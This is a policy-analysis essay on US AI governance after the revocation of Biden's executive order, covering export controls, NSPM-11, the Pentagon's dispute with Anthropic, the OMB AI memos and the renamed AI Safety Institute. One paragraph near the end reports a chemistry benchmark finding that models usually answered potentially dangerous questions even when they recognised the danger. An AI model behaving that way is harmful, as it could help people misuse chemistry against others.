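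The rule also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold that Biden's 2023 order had used for reporting. Simpson Thacher's *BIS Announces Worldwide Export Controls on Advanced Chips and AI Models* (2025) pointed out that the control could reach models that foreigners had trained abroad. Models with openly published weights were exempt. Horowitz explained that the threshold for closed models would rise as open ones improved, since there is little point in restricting a model's weights when anyone can download an equivalent.

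He gave no overall verdict on the rule. He reported the objection of Ken Glueck, an Oracle executive, that low caps would give most of the world's market to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, and added that others doubted Huawei could make good AI chips in large numbers. This disagreement is central because the caps would have cost American companies sales without slowing anyone down if Huawei could fill the orders. Otherwise, buyers would have had to accept the American conditions.

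Horowitz thought the next administration might keep the rule if its officials cared most about holding China back, or repeal it if they saw it as a burden on American companies. He was right about the choice, but his description of a comment period before the regulations "are finalized" makes the rule sound more tentative than it was. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) was an interim final rule, in effect from the day of its release. According to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*, the worldwide licence requirement for chips was due to start on 15 May, the day comments closed, so it would have applied if Trump's officials had done nothing.

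On 13 May 2025, just before companies had to comply with the chip export rule, Commerce announced that it was rescinding the rule and would not enforce it. It said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with the countries in the middle group. Horowitz had also suggested that Trump might keep the cloud provisions and drop the rest. Commerce dropped those too, but the same day it warned companies about letting Chinese developers train models on American chips.

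### The end of the memorandum

Biden's memorandum remained in force for more than sixteen months after the order ended. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which "rescinds and replaces" Biden's memorandum "and associated guidance". NSPM-11 does not name the framework, but the framework clearly counts as associated guidance because it was written to carry out Biden's memorandum. Neither Biden's memorandum nor the framework is in force in late 2026.

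Trump gave officials ninety days, until 3 September, to issue a new policy on AI in national security systems. The policy was to follow the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate, so some of the old safeguards could return. No public version is known. NSPM-11 itself bars agencies from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out unauthorised or unlawful surveillance. It has no high-impact category and does not mention nuclear weapons, although other policies may still require human control over them.

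Commentators disagreed about how much had changed. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) described a decisive shift from putting governance first to putting speed first. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum Removing Guardrails on AI* criticized the lack of guidance agencies now had on how to protect rights. In *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, Klare (2026) found the memorandum more careful than Trump's own first year. In his part of the CFR article, Horowitz saw "more continuity than change", because both presidents wanted faster adoption and held human commanders responsible for the results.

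Horowitz is right about the general policy, since Trump also ordered testing before deployment and said that the use of AI must respect civil liberties. But the continuity is mostly in the principles. An officer could check Biden's framework to see whether a particular use was forbidden. NSPM-11 has three short prohibitions with undefined terms and a general instruction to respect the law and civil liberties. EPIC's complaint is therefore stronger on this point. Horowitz himself doubted whether anyone would trust this White House to carry out a policy of responsible AI, and general principles depend more on that trust than specific bans do.

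### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute that began before NSPM-11 shows that the government's own rules had settled little. The Pentagon started using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, in 2024. Anthropic's contract terms barred using Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the court's opinion. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to write "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next week Hegseth formally declared Claude a supply chain risk, and the department ordered its removal within 180 days.

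Biden's framework was still in force on paper throughout these weeks. The government's limits and the company's were quite different:

| Use | Biden's framework, until June 2026 | NSPM-11, since June 2026 | Anthropic's terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveillance of Americans | No tracking of people solely for exercising their rights; safeguards for real-time biometric tracking | No "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance | No mass surveillance |
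| Autonomous weapons | Left to Directive 3000.09, which allows them under conditions | Same directive, with an update ordered | No lethal autonomous warfare |

On both subjects, Anthropic's terms went further than the government's rules. A programme that gathered data on millions of people without singling anyone out for their beliefs might have been lawful and allowed under the framework, yet still have broken the contract. Anthropic's limits also did not depend on who was president, but they bound only one supplier, and the Pentagon could turn to others. The terms may also have been unclear. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, described a lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

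Anthropic argued that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that domestic surveillance violated fundamental rights (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The government held that military control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company", as acting attorney general Todd Blanche put it (Fox News, *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*). Officials also feared that a restricted model might shut down during an operation. A contract could address this reliability concern by banning remote shutdowns while keeping limits on use.

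The courts have split, partly because Hegseth acted under two different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation, along with Trump's government-wide ban on Anthropic, as unlawful retaliation. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) calls the government's supporting record "slim". On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one, finding the Pentagon's concerns reasonable. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear that case, according to *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (Krumins and Ligon, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

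The litigation is about how the government may treat a supplier that refuses its demands, and a final ruling may leave open what the military may do with AI. Nguyen separated the two issues in his part of the CFR article. In NSPM-11, Trump settled who controls a system once it is in use by telling agencies to ensure that no company can disable or alter one without the government's approval, but he did not settle who decides which uses are acceptable. Nguyen wanted Congress to do that, starting with a ban on unlawful domestic surveillance. A statute would stop a later president from dropping the ban, but it would not resolve the dispute with Anthropic, which was over uses that the Pentagon considered lawful. To resolve that dispute, Congress would have to say which kinds of surveillance and which weapons it forbids.

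## What revoking the order changed

When a president revokes an executive order, its instructions to agencies end. The memos, guidelines and offices that agencies created under the order are separate from it, so they remain until someone with the authority withdraws or closes them. A proposed rule is easier to stop because the agency still has to finish it.

Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025. Three days later he signed *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which required three of his advisers to review everything agencies had done under the old order. Agencies were to suspend, revise or rescind, as far as the law allowed, any measures the advisers found to be obstacles to American "dominance" in AI.

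### Horowitz's argument

Horowitz's post for the Council on Foreign Relations appeared the next day. He argued that the repeal itself had "little substantive impact" because agencies had "essentially completed" the order's tasks before Biden left office. He also assumed, mostly without saying so, that the results stay in force until someone withdraws them. He concluded that the review of the implementing actions would matter more than the repeal.

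The second premise is sound. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* (2025) says that the repeal nullified the order without addressing what agencies had done under it. Trump assumed the same in his own order, since he would not have needed to tell agencies to rescind measures that had already lapsed.

Horowitz got the timetable slightly wrong. He wrote of a "180-day review", but Trump ordered an immediate review with no end date. The 180 days were the deadline for a separate AI Action Plan, which the White House released in July 2025. OMB had 60 days to revise its two memos on how agencies use and buy AI, so the first real evidence of what had changed was due well before the date Horowitz told readers to watch.

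### How much of the work was finished

On the order's first anniversary, the White House said that agencies had completed "more than one hundred" actions on schedule, according to Axios' *AI executive order hits 1 year mark* (2024). Researchers at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) split the order into 150 requirements and looked for public evidence beyond the White House's fact sheets. Of the 21 tasks due within 90 days that the White House called complete, they could confirm 11, according to Stanford HAI's *Tracking U.S. Executive Action on AI*. At 180 days, they could confirm 49 of 69, or 71 percent.

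Some of the unconfirmed tasks may have been finished, because an agency can write a report without publishing it. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that agencies had fully carried out all 13 of the management and hiring requirements it checked. But Stanford last updated its findings in June 2024, before the 270-day deadlines and seven months before the revocation. Horowitz's first premise is plausible, though the evidence for the later tasks is largely the White House's own statements.

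Counting tasks also gives each one equal weight, even though some are open-ended. In January 2024 the White House marked the reporting requirement for AI developers as implemented. Stanford HAI marked it "in progress" because the Commerce Department would have to keep collecting and evaluating the companies' information. The department's rule for regular reports was still a proposal when Trump took office.

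The revocation mattered most here. *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*, an explainer from the advocacy group ARI, notes that Trump also froze new regulations the same day. ARI expected finished work to survive and thought the rest more vulnerable. The Defense Production Act was still in force, so Trump could have told Commerce to continue, but he did not replace the rule until he introduced a voluntary review in June 2026. He had nearly signed a version with a ninety-day review window in May, but Ferren and Nguyen recount that he withdrew it over concerns that such a long wait would hurt American labs in competition with China.

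Matt Pearl of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) interpreted the revocation differently from Horowitz. In CSIS's *Trump's Moves to Modernize U.S. Technology Policy*, he called it a shift away from having the government examine the details of companies' models. He was right about the reporting requirement, and "little substantive impact" understates the effect of ending it. But the government mostly lost future information, since companies are known to have answered only one survey.

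### The memo on agencies' use of AI

Horowitz considered the Office of Management and Budget's March 2024 memo M-24-10, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management*, one of the most important results of the order. The memo is a much better case for his argument because it cites two statutes as well as the order, so it did not depend on the order alone.

The memo required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, publish compliance plans and list their AI uses every year. It also set minimum safeguards for two kinds of AI. "Rights-impacting" systems were those whose output was a principal basis for decisions affecting, for example, someone's civil rights, housing or job. "Safety-impacting" systems could significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure. OMB presumed that some uses belonged in these classes, including software that screens job applicants, identifies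 criminal suspects or moves robots around a workplace, as Sorelle Friedler explained in a collection of comments from Brookings (2024). Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to comply but could seek extensions and waivers.

Federal agencies did the organisational part fairly well. Stanford HAI's *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (2025) found that 86 percent of the larger agencies had filed a compliance plan or a written statement about their AI use. Only 12 percent of the agencies covered by a 2019 Trump order had published the plans it required. But 89 percent of the publicly named chief AI officers already had another main job, and 65 percent of agencies had not asked Congress for money specifically for AI. The data stop in October 2024, before the deadline for the safeguards, so they cannot show whether the safeguards worked.

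The memo outlived the order by about ten weeks. OMB replaced it with M-25-21, which AGORA's *Memo 25-21* dates to 3 April 2025, ten days after Trump's deadline. In announcing the change, the White House (2025) quoted an official who blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy" for the government's slow adoption of AI. The new memo nevertheless kept much of the old one:

| Subject | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
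|---|---|---|
| Uses that need safeguards | "Rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" | A single "high-impact" class |
| Chief AI officers, yearly inventories | Required | Required |
| Impact assessment and testing | Required | Required, and a named person must accept the risk |
| Public notice | Required, in plain language | OMB only encourages consultation |
| Discrimination | Agencies must look for it and reduce it | Agencies record possible effects on civil rights |
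| People affected by a decision | Human review, remedies and opt-outs | Remedies or appeals |
| Deadline for safeguards | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |

Brookings found the continuity between the memos more striking than the change. Langevin (2026) was less reassured in *Who Governs Government AI?*, an analysis for the Federation of American Scientists, because the new memo exempts small, short pilot projects from the full safeguards and lets agencies waive a safeguard more easily. The two assessments are compatible, since chief AI officers kept much the same job after April 2025 but people applying for benefits lost the right to opt out of automated decisions.

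Horowitz rightly focused on the OMB memos and agencies' plans for following them, writing that changes to these would decide whether the shift in practice was small or large. Many requirements survived, partly because not all of them originated with Biden. Trump had required inventories of AI uses in a 2020 order, and Congress had passed its own laws on government AI. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found 94 government-wide requirements still current in July 2025, drawn from five laws, three OMB memos and six executive orders, all six of them Trump's.

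### The three pathways

Horowitz described three ways Trump might deal with Biden's measures. Trump could keep those that supported American leadership and trim whatever he saw as a burden. He could repeal all the main ones and start over, which would prolong uncertainty inside government. Or he could repeal them without replacing them, which would leave each department to adopt AI in its own way.

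Trump used all three:

| Measure | What happened | Closest pathway |
|---|---|---|
| M-24-10, on using AI | OMB replaced it in April 2025 but kept most of its structure | Keep and trim |
| M-24-18, on buying AI | OMB replaced it in April 2025 but kept most of its principles | Keep and trim |
| National security memorandum | Trump left it in force until June 2026, then replaced it | Start afresh, after a long delay |
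| Proposed reporting rule | No final rule is known; a voluntary review followed in June 2026 | No replacement for 16 months |
| AI Safety Institute | It survived under new names | Keep and trim |

In its new purchasing memo, OMB still asks agencies to weigh risks and avoid dependence on one supplier. It adds a protection that Biden's version lacked, requiring vendors to get an agency's express permission before using the agency's unpublished data to train models for sale. OMB also urges agencies to buy American AI.

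Horowitz's list of pathways covers almost everything Trump could have done and doesn't identify the most likely one, so it is hard to fault as a forecast. He also gave a more useful example, suggesting that Trump might keep most of the national security memorandum but cut reporting requirements, which was roughly the situation until June 2026.

He was less successful in linking uneven practice to the third pathway, because practice was also uneven under M-25-21, even though that memo applies across government. Langevin found that the Department of Homeland Security had its own framework for identifying high-risk systems, while the small Court Services and Offender Supervision Agency was still developing its policy on waivers. Her explanation is that agencies with money and technical staff can build their own safeguards and others struggle to, so replacing a memo does not solve the problem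 unless smaller agencies also get help.

### The AI Safety Institute

Horowitz noted that Trump's January 2025 order did not mention the AI Safety Institute. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo had announced the institute on 1 November 2023, two days after Biden signed his order. It was a new body within NIST and was meant to help carry out Biden's order. It later signed agreements with leading AI companies and tested their models before release.

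Horowitz wrote that the institute needed strengthening. He wanted it to be the main point of contact on frontier AI between government and companies, and between the United States and its allies. He reasoned that it could speed up trustworthy innovation, follow advances in the most capable models and check that commercial releases did not help an adversary design biological weapons.

The institute survived the revocation, but it has not become the strong body he had in mind. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and by October 2026 it was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story.

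Its leadership has been unstable too. In April 2026 a new director lost the job within days of being hired. The next director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026). The head of NIST has since also served as the centre's acting director. By November the centre had still not resumed publishing its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think the connection could bring the centre more money and influence, though there is no sign yet of extra funding.

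The centre still does technical work. In October 2026 Scale AI released DualChem, a 600-question chemistry test it developed with the centre. The questions cover realistic tasks that could serve good or bad ends, such as synthesising a protein. The roughly 30 frontier models Scale tested got about half the answers right, and the best got about 67 percent, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). Models usually answered even when they recognised that a question might be dangerous. Horowitz wanted the institute to look for this kind of misuse, and the government chose the subject. But the NSA, not the centre, decides which models fall under Trump's 2026 review, so the centre is hardly the focal point he proposed.

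Congress could still strengthen the centre. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill to write the centre into law and authorise $20 million a year for it, as Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reported. The bill's sponsor, Jay Obernolte, called that sum "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew the right figure. Even $20 million would double the centre's current budget, and a statute would make the centre harder for a later president to close.

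### AI at the Justice Department

The program's third signed post on the order's aftermath, *AI in the Federal Government* (August 2025), covers what agencies had built. Elbaum and Hippold examined the Justice Department's entries in the federal inventory of AI uses from the end of 2024. They argued that the inventory overstates the number of uses because agencies often list systems as if each were a separate use. The Energy Department, for example, had listed one AI word processor three times.

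They therefore grouped the Justice Department's 240 reported systems by purpose and found about 100 to 110 distinct uses, an average of a little over two systems per use. They did not publish their rules for deciding when two systems served the same use, and the range suggests that some cases required judgment.

About 70 percent of the systems were operational. Fewer than 5 percent were department-wide, and almost 70 percent belonged to a single bureau. The department had twelve licence-plate readers and nine systems for transcribing audio and video. An FBI analyst reviewing the evidence in one case might need seven separate AI systems, and moving data between them takes time and can introduce errors. Elbaum and Hippold wanted purchasing to be faster and visible across the department, and they wanted AI that supports an entire workflow.

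This is good evidence of fragmentation in one department, though some of the duplication may have a purpose. Bureaus have different legal powers and security needs, and the authors conceded that the pattern may reflect organisational boundaries. They also called adoption a bipartisan goal that had produced only "an early work in progress". But their data come from the last weeks of Biden's term, so they cannot show what changed under Trump.

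Elbaum and Hippold's findings also cannot show that Biden's order failed, because they did not compare the department with its own past or with other departments, and many of the systems may be older than the order. The inventory suggests that Biden's policy had some success. Friedler had complained in November 2024 that the Justice Department listed only four AI uses in 2023, none of them facial recognition, although GAO had found that it used facial recognition extensively. The department can hardly have built more than 200 systems in a year, so OMB's clearer instructions, issued under Biden, probably made it disclose systems it already had.

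Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports that federal agencies listed 710 AI uses in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, when the total rose by 69 percent. The revocation evidently did not stop adoption, though better reporting accounts for some of the growth. The increase was uneven, with large agencies listing an average of 211 uses each in 2025 and small ones five. Nearly 60 percent of uses with a known status were still pilots or not yet deployed, so the Justice Department, where most systems were already running in 2024, is not typical.

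The figures on safeguards are more worrying. More than 85 percent of the high-impact uses in operation in 2025 lacked some of the risk information that OMB required. Agencies filed these inventories before the April 2026 deadline for the safeguards, which may explain some of the gaps. Of the uses that Brookings could match between 2024 and 2025, 32 lost their higher-risk label, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, one of which helps FBI field offices sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency said the AI was not the "principal basis" for a decision. A tool can matter a great deal without meeting that test if it affects which threats an agent reads first.

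Biden's order had also started a hiring drive that was expected to bring in about 250 AI and related specialists by summer 2024 and 500 more over the following year. Brookings counted 318 job listings that mentioned AI skills in 2024, but only 160 for full-time AI roles from the start of 2025 until its report the following April. Many of the new specialists were still on probation, and so easy to dismiss, when the Trump administration cut the federal workforce, though nobody knows how many left.
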